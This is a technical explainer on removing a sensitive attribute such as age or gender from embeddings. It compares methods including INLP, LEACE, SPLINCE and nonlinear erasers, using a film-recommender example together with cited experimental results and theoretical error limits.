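Zeroing looks better for documentaries only because it leaves some information about age in the embedding. That information is the sum of dimensions 3 and 4, which is also all that remains of the taste for documentaries. If the analyst removed this sum too, she would lose the taste completely.

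The figures in the last column follow a general rule. Let x be a whitened embedding, α the list of correlations between age and each dimension of x, and β the corresponding list for a taste. The best linear prediction of the taste is β·x, which explains a share |β|² of the taste's variance, where |β|² is the sum of β's squared entries.

A linear probe can learn nothing about age exactly when age has zero covariance with every dimension, a condition that Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, call linear guardedness. To reach it, the analyst has to remove the direction of α. Call the angle between α and β θ. The part of β that lies along α has length |β| cos θ, and the removal destroys it. By Pythagoras, the explained variance falls from |β|² to

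|β|² − |β|² cos² θ = |β|² (1 − cos² θ).

So the embedding loses a fraction cos² θ of its power to predict the taste. In whitened space, cos θ is the correlation between the best linear predictions of age and of the taste.

| Correlation between the two predictions | Share of explained variance lost | If the embedding explained 40% before, it now explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 38.4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
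| 0.8 | 64% | 14.4% |

Because the loss is the square of the correlation, it is very small when the correlation is weak and large when it is strong. The relevant correlation is between the embedding's predictions of age and taste, and it can be higher than the correlation between actual age and actual taste that a survey would measure. Suppose the embedding explains half of the variance in age and half of the variance in a taste, and the unexplained parts are unrelated. A correlation of 0.3 between actual age and actual taste then means a correlation of 0.6 between the predictions, so the loss is 36% rather than 9%.

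Zeroing dimensions removes a share of a taste's explained variance equal to the share of |β|² that comes from those dimensions, whatever the taste's correlation with age. It can therefore remove a taste that has nothing to do with age. Across many tastes, zeroing several dimensions also removes more than removing a single direction does. In an embedding of a hundred whitened dimensions, we can describe everything a linear model could use as a hundred uncorrelated tastes. The squared cosines between these tastes and any one direction sum to 1, so removing one direction removes the equivalent of one taste in total, while zeroing a dozen dimensions removes the equivalent of twelve.

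Removing even one direction can make recommendations much worse if they depend heavily on it. In the example with four users, the factor that separated the age groups accounted for three quarters of the variation in their choices.

The rule needs whitened embeddings because scores along perpendicular directions can be correlated in raw embeddings. Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 4 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the scores along them have a correlation of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Removing one score would therefore also remove 0.6² = 36% of the variance in the other.

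Methods such as LEACE and SPLICE remove the same direction but differ in how they adjust the rest of the embedding. Holsteg and colleagues prove that this difference doesn't affect the predictions of a linear model refitted afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), so the loss depends only on what was removed. The proof covers linear prediction, so limits on what any method could keep require a separate argument.

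### How a probe mistakes taste for age

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows which direction encodes age. In practice she has to find it with a probe, and the probe may rely on tastes even if it could predict age without them.

For example, suppose an embedding has one dimension for age and another for a taste for westerns. The age dimension is positive for every older user and negative for every younger one, so a probe can predict age group from it alone. Its value is 1 or −1 for borderline users and 3 or −3 for the others. On the westerns dimension, older borderline users have a value of 0.5 and younger ones −0.5. Among the other users, 0.5 and −0.5 are equally common in both age groups.

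A probe that used only the age dimension would classify everybody correctly, and the closest users would be 1 away from its boundary. This distance is called the margin, and a common way to train classifiers is to maximize it. If the probe gives a weight of 0.89 to age and 0.45 to westerns, the margin grows to 0.89 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 1.12. So training produces a probe that uses the taste for westerns, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

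If the analyst ranks dimensions by their weight in such a probe, she may delete the one for westerns. Removing the probe's direction instead also distorts the westerns dimension, which becomes 0.8 times its old value minus 0.4 times the age dimension. Suppose an older user has 3 on age, a younger user has −3, and both have 0.5 on westerns. After the removal, the older user has −0.8 on westerns and the younger user has 1.6. A recommender that still uses this dimension as a measure of taste for westerns would offer them to the younger user but not the older one, although it treated both alike before the removal.

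Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove a general version of this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their lemma assumes that the features caused by the trait are separate from the features for the main task, and are enough to classify everyone correctly by trait. A "clean" probe uses only the trait's features. If the task features can also separate the two groups among the few examples closest to the clean probe's boundary, the probe with the largest margin always gives the task features some weight. Logistic regression, a common choice of probe, approaches this largest-margin solution if trained long enough on data that a line can separate perfectly.

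Kumar and colleagues then tested a method called iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats. They used three real text data sets and a synthetic one. In one data set, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the trait to remove was the author's gender. They first trained task classifiers on examples in which the trait never varied, so the classifiers did not use it. They then kept these classifiers fixed, so removing only the trait should have left their accuracy unchanged.

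Accuracy fell instead. In the synthetic data, it fell faster when the task and the trait were more strongly correlated, eventually reaching 50%, which is no better than guessing. It also fell to the level of guessing on a data set about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the trait was the presence of words such as "no" and "never", whenever there was any correlation. On the two Twitter data sets, any correlation brought accuracy below 60%.

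Stopping the removals early does not solve the problem. In one synthetic test where the task and trait labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after several removals. By then, changing the trait in a sentence moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. As in the westerns example, the method had mixed the trait into the features the classifier used.

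To detect this, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score, based on the people or examples that break the usual correlation. For a film recommender, these might be older users who dislike westerns and younger users who like them. The score compares a classifier's accuracy on this minority with that of a clean classifier:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the classifier ÷ accuracy of a clean classifier)|.

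If a clean classifier correctly classifies 80% of the minority and the one under test correctly classifies 60%, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the classifier does as well as a clean one. The same formula works for probes, and in the synthetic experiment the probe's score rose close to 1 during the early removals.

The theory assumes a fixed embedding with neatly separated features, and the experiments used text, so the size of the effect in recommenders is uncertain. But the film analyst can check for it in her own data by training a second age probe only on users who like westerns, so that this taste no longer helps to predict age. She can then compare the two probes on users whose taste in westerns is unusual for their age. If the original probe does much worse than the second, some of the dimensions on her list are probably there because they encode a taste for westerns.

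## Removing a direction instead of dimensions

The film analyst can avoid much of the damage by removing a direction from the embeddings instead of zeroing dimensions, but she has to find the right direction. Since 2020, researchers have developed several methods for this, mainly for text embeddings. The methods differ in which directions they remove and how they adjust the rest of the embedding.

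Four users are enough to show how the methods differ. Their embeddings come from an example in *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the methods. Suppose the first dimension is a user's taste for westerns, either 1 or −1. The second is that taste plus the user's age group, which is 1 for older users and −1 for younger ones. Each combination of age and taste occurs once, so the two are unrelated, but the second dimension mixes them.

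| User | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, likes westerns | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Younger, likes westerns | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Older, dislikes westerns | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Younger, dislikes westerns | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

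### Iterative nullspace projection

The oldest of these methods is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the one that Kumar and colleagues tested. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Null It Out*. In detail, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute. The probe's weights form a direction w.
2. Subtract from every embedding its component along w, so that x becomes x − (w·x / w·w) w. This probe now gives the same answer for everyone.
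3. Train a new probe on the changed embeddings and repeat, until no probe does better than guessing the most common group.

For the four users, INLP's first probe has weights (−1, 1), because the age group is exactly the second number minus the first. Removing this direction replaces both of a user's numbers with their average. A new probe can still classify three of the four users by age correctly, so INLP runs a second round. This removes the only direction left and turns every embedding into (0, 0), which also deletes the taste for westerns, even though it had nothing to do with age.

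The reason is that a good probe corrects for other things, here by subtracting the taste for westerns to measure age more accurately. Its weights therefore include that taste. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that, for linear regression, removing one direction is enough. This direction is the list of covariances between the attribute and each dimension, which is (0, 1) in the example. INLP generally starts with a different direction, so it may have to remove more directions than necessary.

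In practice, this method can remove a great many directions. *Null It Out* used 35 rounds to hide gender in word embeddings, and 300 probes to hide it in embeddings of short biographies from the language model BERT. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from these biographies fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it predicted their profession correctly fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points.

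INLP also lowered accuracy more when the attribute was more strongly correlated with the task. In another experiment, the task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the attribute to hide was whether its author wrote African American or Standard American English. When the two were unrelated, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the original classifier had benefited from the correlation. But 67% is also well below the 75% accuracy after INLP in the uncorrelated case, so INLP probably damaged information about sentiment as well.

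### Removing the covariance in one step

Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, finds the covariance direction directly. It calculates the average embedding of each group and removes the direction from one average to the other. In the example, the averages are (0, 1) for older users and (0, −1) for younger ones, so it removes the second dimension and leaves the taste for westerns in the first.

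When there are more than two groups, mean projection removes one fewer direction than the number of groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested it on word embeddings from three classes (male, female and neutral). Two projections reduced a linear probe's accuracy to 34.1%, about the same as the 34.9% INLP reached with many more projections.

In this test, INLP raised the correlation between word-embedding similarities and human judgements from 0.37 to 0.49, while mean projection left it at 0.37. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same increase by following mean projection with random projections, so the improvement came from removing directions in general rather than from removing gender.

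*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) extends the idea to several attributes at once with spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL computes the covariance between every dimension and every attribute, uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that covary most with the attributes, and removes them. For a single attribute with two groups, SAL is the same as mean projection.

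*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* also proposes a method, RLACE, that trains a probe and a projection of limited size against each other. RLACE adjusts the probe's weights to reduce its error and the projection to increase that error. For classification, the solution has no formula, so RLACE alternates between the two in small steps. In the LEACE paper's test on the biographies, RLACE came close to perfect erasure, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

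### Why zero covariance hides the attribute from linear probes

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) formally defines linear guardedness, and the LEACE paper proves that it is equivalent to zero covariance between the attribute and every dimension.

The proof is easiest to follow with two groups, one of which contains a share p of the users. The covariance between a dimension and group membership is p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' averages on that dimension. If the covariance is zero for every dimension, the two groups therefore have the same average embedding.

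If the two groups have the same average embedding, any linear probe gives them the same average output. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least as high as the loss at the group's average output. The probe therefore can do no better than guessing that one output for everyone. If the average embeddings differ, a probe can improve on the best constant guess by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ.

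This guarantee covers a probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose that three older users score 1 in some direction and a fourth scores −3, while three younger users score −1 and a fourth scores 3. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression would give this direction no weight, even though a cut-off at zero classifies six of the eight users correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also point out that a few outliers can shift an average. They propose a version based on a multidimensional median, but computing that median exactly is too slow for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

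The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes either. After INLP had reduced a linear probe's accuracy on word embeddings to chance, a small neural network could still identify gender with 85% accuracy.

In a recommender that uses the dot product, a film's score is a weighted sum of the user's numbers. Equal averages after erasure therefore give every film the same average score among older users as among younger ones, though the two groups' top tens can still differ. The result also holds for age in years if the probe is a linear regression that minimises squared error.

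### LEACE

Zero covariance determines which direction has to go, but it leaves open what should happen to the rest of the embedding. LEACE ("least-squares concept erasure") makes the smallest change that achieves it, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new embeddings. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the average embedding and whiten the result.
2. Find the part of each whitened embedding that lies along the direction of covariance with the attribute.
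3. Undo the whitening for this part and subtract it from the original embedding.

As a formula, this is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ),

where μ is the average embedding, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P projects onto the whitened covariance with the attribute.

For a single attribute, the formula has a simpler form that makes the comparison with the other methods clear. Let c be the list of covariances between the attribute and the dimensions, and let w be the weights of the best least-squares probe. Then

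r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / w·c] c.

LEACE uses the probe to estimate how much of the attribute an embedding contains, then subtracts that amount along the covariance direction. INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps, and mean projection uses the covariance direction for both. In the example, the probe direction w is (−1, 1) and the covariance direction c is (0, 1), so LEACE subtracts exactly the user's age group from the second dimension and leaves the taste for westerns. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection, which deletes the whole second dimension.

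The analyst needs to know users' ages only to estimate the covariances. She can fit LEACE on the few thousand users in her survey and then apply it to everyone, although errors in the estimates will leave some information about age in the embeddings.

In the LEACE paper, LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from one layer of the language model BERT. INLP removed 360, and afterwards a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one.

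On the biographies, applying LEACE without retraining the profession classifier reduced its accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women from 19.8 to 8.4 points. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 15.8 points. The gap can widen because gender can be undetectable in the data as a whole but still detectable within a single profession, such as nursing, as *Null It Out* explains. In that paper's biography experiment, each INLP probe was trained on only one profession, which may be why the gap stayed small there even with a retrained classifier.

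### SPLINCE

LEACE keeps the change small without regard to what the embedding is for. Holstege and colleagues (2025) extended it with a method called SPLINCE, or SPLICE in some versions of their paper, which also protects a chosen task. Let Σxz be the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, and Σxy the covariance between the embedding and the task label, for example whether a user likes musicals. SPLINCE looks for the projection P that changes the embeddings least under two constraints:

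- PΣxz = 0, so the covariance with the attribute disappears.
- PΣxy = Σxy, so the covariance with the task label stays exactly the same.

SPLINCE requires that the two covariances share no direction after whitening. If they share one, no projection can satisfy both constraints, because it would have to both delete and preserve that direction. With one attribute and one taste, this happens only if the best linear predictions of the two are perfectly correlated. With several tastes, it happens whenever a weighted combination of their directions gives the attribute's direction. A recommender with thousands of films and a hundred dimensions will almost always have such a combination, so SPLINCE can protect only some tastes.

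SPLINCE and LEACE are identical if the attribute and the taste are uncorrelated after whitening, as is the case for westerns in the four-user example. They differ for musicals in the earlier four-dimensional example, where the taste had a correlation of 0.64 with age. Suppose the weights for predicting this taste stay fixed and its score has a standard deviation of 1 before the removal.

| Musicals score | Standard deviation | Covariance with the original score | Correlation with the original score |
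|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After LEACE | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| After SPLINCE | 1.30 | 1 | 0.77 |

SPLINCE restores the covariance by amplifying what is left of the taste. It doesn't recover anything that LEACE removed, so the correlation is the same as after LEACE. The more strongly the taste correlates with age, the more SPLINCE has to amplify what is left. At a correlation of 0.9 with age, the standard deviation after SPLINCE would be 2.3.

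### When the choice of projection makes no difference

Holstege and colleagues prove that this difference disappears if a linear model is refitted to the projected embeddings without regularisation. If two projections remove the same subspace and the best fit is unique, linear or logistic regressions refitted on each set of embeddings make identical predictions. The theorem applies to LEACE, SPLINCE and SAL (if SAL removes every direction that covaries with the attribute). It doesn't apply to INLP, which usually removes a larger subspace.

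The proof uses the fact that when two projections delete the same subspace, users who become identical under one also become identical under the other. An invertible linear map therefore converts one set of embeddings into the other, and refitting the weights can compensate for this map. In the four-user example, mean projection turns a taste s for westerns into (s, 0), and LEACE turns it into (s, s). A model can recover s with the weights (1, 0) after mean projection and (0.5, 0.5) after LEACE.

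Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, report results that fit the theorem. They compared erasers on one image and three text data sets, using worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and attribute. LEACE and SPLINCE scored the same on three data sets (13.71%, 50.45% and 52.59%). On the fourth, LEACE scored 59.47% and SPLINCE scored 58.98%.

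Regularisation breaks the equivalence. A common penalty is the sum of squared weights, which is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). The model would therefore make more use of the taste for westerns after LEACE than after mean projection, although both sets of embeddings contain it in full.

The choice matters even more if the model that reads the embeddings stays frozen. A film with the fixed embedding (0, 1) has a score equal to the user's second number. After mean projection that score is 0 for every user, but after LEACE it is still 1 for the two users who like westerns and −1 for the two who don't.

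Large language models show the same effect, since each layer processes the output of the one before with fixed weights. The LEACE paper erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how many bits the model needed to predict each byte of text. The number of bits per byte rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

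### Recommenders with fixed item embeddings

If a service changes its user embeddings but keeps its item embeddings, each item embedding acts as a fixed readout of the user embeddings. The equivalence theorem then doesn't apply, so the choice of projection can change the recommendations. Holstege and colleagues expect SPLINCE to do better than LEACE when the readout is fixed, but say they have no theory of when it should.

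A strong argument for using LEACE with the dot product is that, of all linear methods that achieve linear guardedness, it changes every film's scores least, as measured by the average squared change. This is because its proof of the smallest change applies both to the whole embedding and to any fixed weighted sum of its dimensions, and a film's score is such a sum. In the musicals example, the average squared change in the score is 0.41 with LEACE and 0.69 with SPLINCE.

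If the item embeddings are the weights that unregularised least squares would choose for the original user embeddings, the scores after LEACE are already the best linear predictions that the remaining information allows, so refitting the item embeddings would not improve them. Real recommenders use regularisation and other losses, so this holds only approximately. Still, LEACE is the natural first choice for a service whose users will keep showing the same correlation between age and taste. SPLINCE could suit a service that prioritises a few particular tastes or expects the correlation to weaken, though amplifying some scores may push those films too high in people's lists.

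Alternatively, the service can retrain its item embeddings on the changed user embeddings. This makes the choice matter less, but every other system that uses the user embeddings would also have to adapt. At companies that share embeddings as widely as Meta and YouTube do, that could mean retraining many models.

### Tests with rising correlation

Holstege and colleagues experimented on text and images, so their results bear on recommenders only indirectly. In one experiment, they removed information about gender and had a classifier tell from a biography whether someone was a professor. In the other, they removed information about the language (English, German or French) and had a classifier detect toxic comments. They varied the correlation between task and attribute in the training data, refitted the last layer with regularisation each time, and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated.

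As the correlation rose, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL on both data sets, in both overall and worst-group accuracy. In the most extreme version of the biography data, gender matched the profession label for 90% of people. In that version, LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance between the embeddings and the profession label and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by design.

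LEACE left the same linear information about professions in the embeddings, but on a smaller scale, where a regularised classifier makes less use of it. When Holstege and colleagues made the regularisation very weak, the differences between the methods became indistinguishable from zero.

With all 28 professions and their natural correlation with gender, there was little left to gain:

| Method | Accuracy with the original last layer | Accuracy with a refitted last layer |
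|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| SAL | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 81.6% |

Refitting recovered nearly everything lost with SAL, and LEACE lost almost nothing even without refitting. The correlation between age and taste in a film service is probably closer to this case than to the 90% one, at least for most films.

### The Llama profession test

In the clearest test with a frozen reader, Holstege and colleagues gave Meta's Llama language models the beginnings of sentences, such as "the plumber wanted that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for plumbers and low for nurses, and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to remove the stereotype and keep the fact. The table shows how much the odds of "he" were multiplied when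 either score rose by one unit, so a value of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Method | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| | SAL | 0.84 | 4.81 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
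| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the effect of the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SAL damaged the factual effect the most. SPLINCE always kept more of it than LEACE, but in both Llama 2 models it made the effect considerably stronger than it was originally. LEACE came closer to leaving factual gender unchanged in the Llama 2 models, while SPLINCE came closer in Llama 3 8B.

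We would expect this excess from a method that amplifies, and it can build up over several layers. When Holstege and colleagues applied SPLINCE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual coefficient reached 78.17, five times its original value, compared with 26.12 for LEACE. In a different test, where the model had to identify which profession a pronoun referred to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models, but its performance declined as they applied it to more layers.

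### Separating the attribute and the task before erasure

Refining the projection may not be enough when the attribute and the task are very strongly correlated. In the Waterbirds image data set, the task is to classify birds and the attribute to hide is the background. Pont and Garth measured a worst-group accuracy of 56.5% on this data set before erasure and 13.7% after either LEACE or SPLINCE.

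They therefore added a step before erasure that learns to transform the embeddings so as to reduce interference, the extent to which erasing one concept makes the other harder to predict. With this step, worst-group accuracy after LEACE rose to 74.5% on Waterbirds. Across seven erasure methods and the four data sets, the average gain was 21.9 points, and a linear probe still recovered little about the attribute.

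The equivalence theorem implies that rotating or rescaling the embeddings before LEACE would not change the predictions of a refitted linear model without regularisation. Such a gain must therefore come from something else in the new step, such as transforming the embeddings nonlinearly or discarding some of their information.

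## How much accuracy must be lost when the attribute is fully hidden

LEACE and similar methods hide age only from linear probes. To hide it from every probe, a service has to make its embeddings statistically independent of age, which means older and younger users have the same distribution of embeddings. If the two groups differ in taste, this makes some errors unavoidable.

### A lower limit on errors

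Suppose 60% of older users and 20% of younger users like classic films (the groups' base rates). A classifier that uses only age-independent embeddings must predict "yes" for the same share of each group. If that share is 40%, at least 20% of older users get a wrong "no" and at least 20% of younger users get a wrong "yes". Any other share between 20% and 60% lowers one group's minimum error rate and raises the other's by the same amount. A share outside that range increases the sum of the two rates.

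| Share of "yes" answers in both groups | Minimum error, older | Minimum error, younger | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 40 points |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 80 points |

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general rule. If p₁ and p₂ are the two base rates, then

error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

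To prove this, let q be the share of "yes" answers, which is the same in both groups. Each wrong answer changes the number of "yes" answers by one, so a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and q. The two distances, |p₁ − q| and |q − p₂|, add up to at least |p₁ − p₂|. In the example the sum is at least 40 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more.

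We can see where the errors come from with ten older users, six of whom like classics, and ten younger users, two of whom do. To hide age, the service gives each older user the same embedding as a different younger user. It can pair two older fans with the two younger fans, and the four older non-fans with four younger non-fans. The remaining four older fans must share embeddings with the remaining four younger non-fans. Any classifier will be wrong about one person in each of these last four pairs, or 20% of all users. Answering "no" for everyone would be wrong for 40%, so a classifier that was perfect before age was hidden loses half of its advantage over this guess.

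The overall error rate can hide the problem when one group is small. If 95% of users are young and the classifier predicts "yes" for 20% of each group, it can be wrong about only 2% of all users but 40% of the older ones.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Fair Learning* that if embeddings are independent of the sensitive attribute, so is any prediction made from them alone. A company that shares such embeddings between systems therefore accepts a minimum error in predicting every taste whose base rate differs between groups.

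### What the limit does not cover

The theorem assumes a yes-or-no outcome and a classifier that doesn't receive the user's age separately. Zhao and Gordon state it for two groups but say it extends to more.

It also sets a minimum for the total error, not for the extra error from hiding the attribute. If a classifier already misclassifies 25% of each group, its two error rates add up to 50 points, so a minimum of 40 doesn't force any further loss. Zhao and Gordon's experiment was a case like this. They predicted high income from 1994 US census data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had a high income, so the minimum was 19.7 points. To hide gender, they trained their network against a second network, which was trained to predict gender from the first network's internal representation.

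| Weight given to hiding gender | Sum of the two error rates | Gap between men and women in "high income" predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

The errors were above the minimum from the start. Accuracy fell by two points as most of the gap closed. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 6.5 points and barely narrowed the gap further. That second loss seems to come more from the training method than from the base rates.

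When the base rates are equal, the minimum error is zero for a single taste, but a recommender that has to predict many tastes may still have to make errors. Suppose older users like either both westerns and musicals or neither, and younger users like exactly one of the two. If half of each group likes westerns and half likes musicals, the system can predict either taste alone without error while hiding age. But the two tastes together reveal age. An older and a younger user who share an embedding always disagree about one of the genres, so the system can't predict both users' tastes without error.

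The limit doesn't translate directly into ranking quality either. A service could put two classics in everyone's top ten. As a prediction that every user likes classics, this is wrong for 40% of older users and 80% of younger ones, yet every fan of classics finds something to watch. A shorter list has less room to cover different tastes. For example, if a classic ranks first for 60% of older users and 20% of younger ones, hiding age will change the top item for some users.

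If a company hides age imperfectly, Zhao and Gordon prove that the minimum falls by the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings. This distance is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of a "yes" that any yes-or-no test on the embeddings could find. It equals 2b − 1, where b is the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe. If b is 60%, the minimum in the classics example falls from 40 points to 20, and if b is 70%, it disappears. A real probe may be weaker than the best possible one, and then the true minimum is lower than the one calculated from its score. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that the minimum also disappears if the groups' embeddings have to match only among people with the same taste.

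### How much other information can survive

Zhao and Gordon's limit is about predicting one outcome. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) instead derives how many bits of information in the whole embedding can survive erasure. If all twenty users in the pairing example start with different embeddings, specifying one of them takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

Perfect erasure means that the new embedding Z shares no information with the attribute A. According to the paper, this is achievable whenever there are more possible embeddings than groups. The information that Z can keep about the original embedding X then has an upper limit:

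I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the original embedding that remains when we know the person's group. In the example, knowing the age group leaves ten candidates, or 3.3 bits, so hiding age loses only one bit. Pairing older with younger users reaches this limit, because a new embedding and an age group together identify one original embedding. If an eraser keeps more than H(X | A), each extra bit reveals at least one bit about age.

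A loss of one bit is compatible with a 20% error rate because the limit on information depends only on how many embeddings stay distinguishable, not on whether people who share an embedding have similar tastes.

| How the service pairs older and younger users | Information kept | Errors about classics |
|---|---|---|
| By taste, as far as possible | 3.3 bits | 20% |
| At random | 3.3 bits | 28% on average |
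| With as many opposite tastes as possible | 3.3 bits | 40% |

All three pairings hide age perfectly and keep the maximum amount of information, but the last one predicts a taste for classics no better than answering "no" for everyone. If a recommender needs to preserve taste, its objective therefore has to account for taste explicitly, for example by penalising changes in the recommendations.

The paper's method reaches the limit when the groups' distributions have the same set of probabilities, even if those probabilities belong to different embeddings in each group. When the probabilities themselves differ, the method assigns new embeddings partly at random. It can still hide the attribute perfectly, but it keeps less information, and the best way to do this is an open problem.

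The theory also assumes a finite set of possible embeddings, none of which occurs in more than one group. That is reasonable for a fixed list of words but less so for a service where new users bring new embeddings. The researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples when they tested their method on word embeddings and on OpenAI embeddings of online comments. The method hid gender and religion better than earlier nonlinear methods and kept about as much of the original embeddings, but it did not erase either attribute perfectly.

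### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE can seem to escape these limits, because it often costs almost no accuracy. To see why, suppose that one dimension of an embedding gives the age group and another is 1 for users who like classics and 0 for everyone else. LEACE removes whatever age predicts linearly. In the 60% and 20% population, this subtracts 0.6 from the taste of every older user and 0.2 from that of every younger user, and all the remaining information fits in one number:

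| | Likes classics | Does not like classics |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Younger | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Both groups now average zero, as linear guardedness requires. But each of the four values belongs to only one age group, so a simple decision tree can recover everyone's age. A classifier can also identify fans of classics without error, because their values are positive. LEACE can preserve taste completely here without breaking Zhao and Gordon's rule because the embeddings still depend on age.

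*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves a limit on what a later linear yes-or-no classifier can reveal after linear erasure. If the two groups are equally large and no linear yes-or-no probe beats guessing by more than ε, the classifier's rates of "yes" answers for the two groups differ by at most 2ε. In the example, a cut-off at zero identifies the age group of 70% of users, 20 points better than guessing, so ε is 20 points. The classifier for classics answers "yes" for 60% of older users and 20% of younger ones, and this 40-point difference is the largest the theorem allows.

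This protection fails when the classifier chooses among more than two answers. In the population where older users like both westerns and musicals or neither, and younger users like exactly one, the group averages are equal, so linear guardedness holds here too. But a classifier that sorts users into four types, one for each combination of tastes, reveals each user's age group. It can do this because choosing the type with the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear. A recommender based on the dot product makes the same kind of choice when it picks the highest-scoring film from thousands.

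The researchers tested this on the biographies after erasing gender from BERT's embeddings with RLACE. They trained linear classifiers specifically to make gender recoverable, and these could recover it almost perfectly with only four to eight possible labels, which did not stand for professions. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed much less about gender.

### Erasers for nonlinear probes

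FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023) train a neural network to change the embeddings so that nonlinear probes fail too. They spread out the embeddings of people in the same group until they no longer share recognisable features. KRaM does this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. Both methods can handle continuous attributes such as age in years.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced a simpler method based on density matching, called LEOPARD. It learns which dimensions to keep after a rotation, so that the two groups' distributions become as similar as possible. It measures the difference between them with the maximum mean discrepancy:

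MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are different members of one group, y and y′ are different members of the other, and k is a kernel that is close to 1 for nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The result is zero if people are no closer to members of their own group than to members of the other. With the paper's kernel, this happens only when the two distributions are identical.

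Density matching alone had trouble removing strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also tried applying a version of LEACE before it. They compared the methods on GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word embeddings, using a neural network to distinguish male-associated from female-associated words. They tested embedding quality by correlating the similarity between word embeddings with human ratings of 196 word pairs.

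| Treatment of the GloVe embeddings | Accuracy for gender | Word-similarity quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 |
| Density matching, 75 dimensions kept | 57.3% | 0.45 |
| LEACE, then density matching, 125 dimensions kept | 51.8% | 0.64 |

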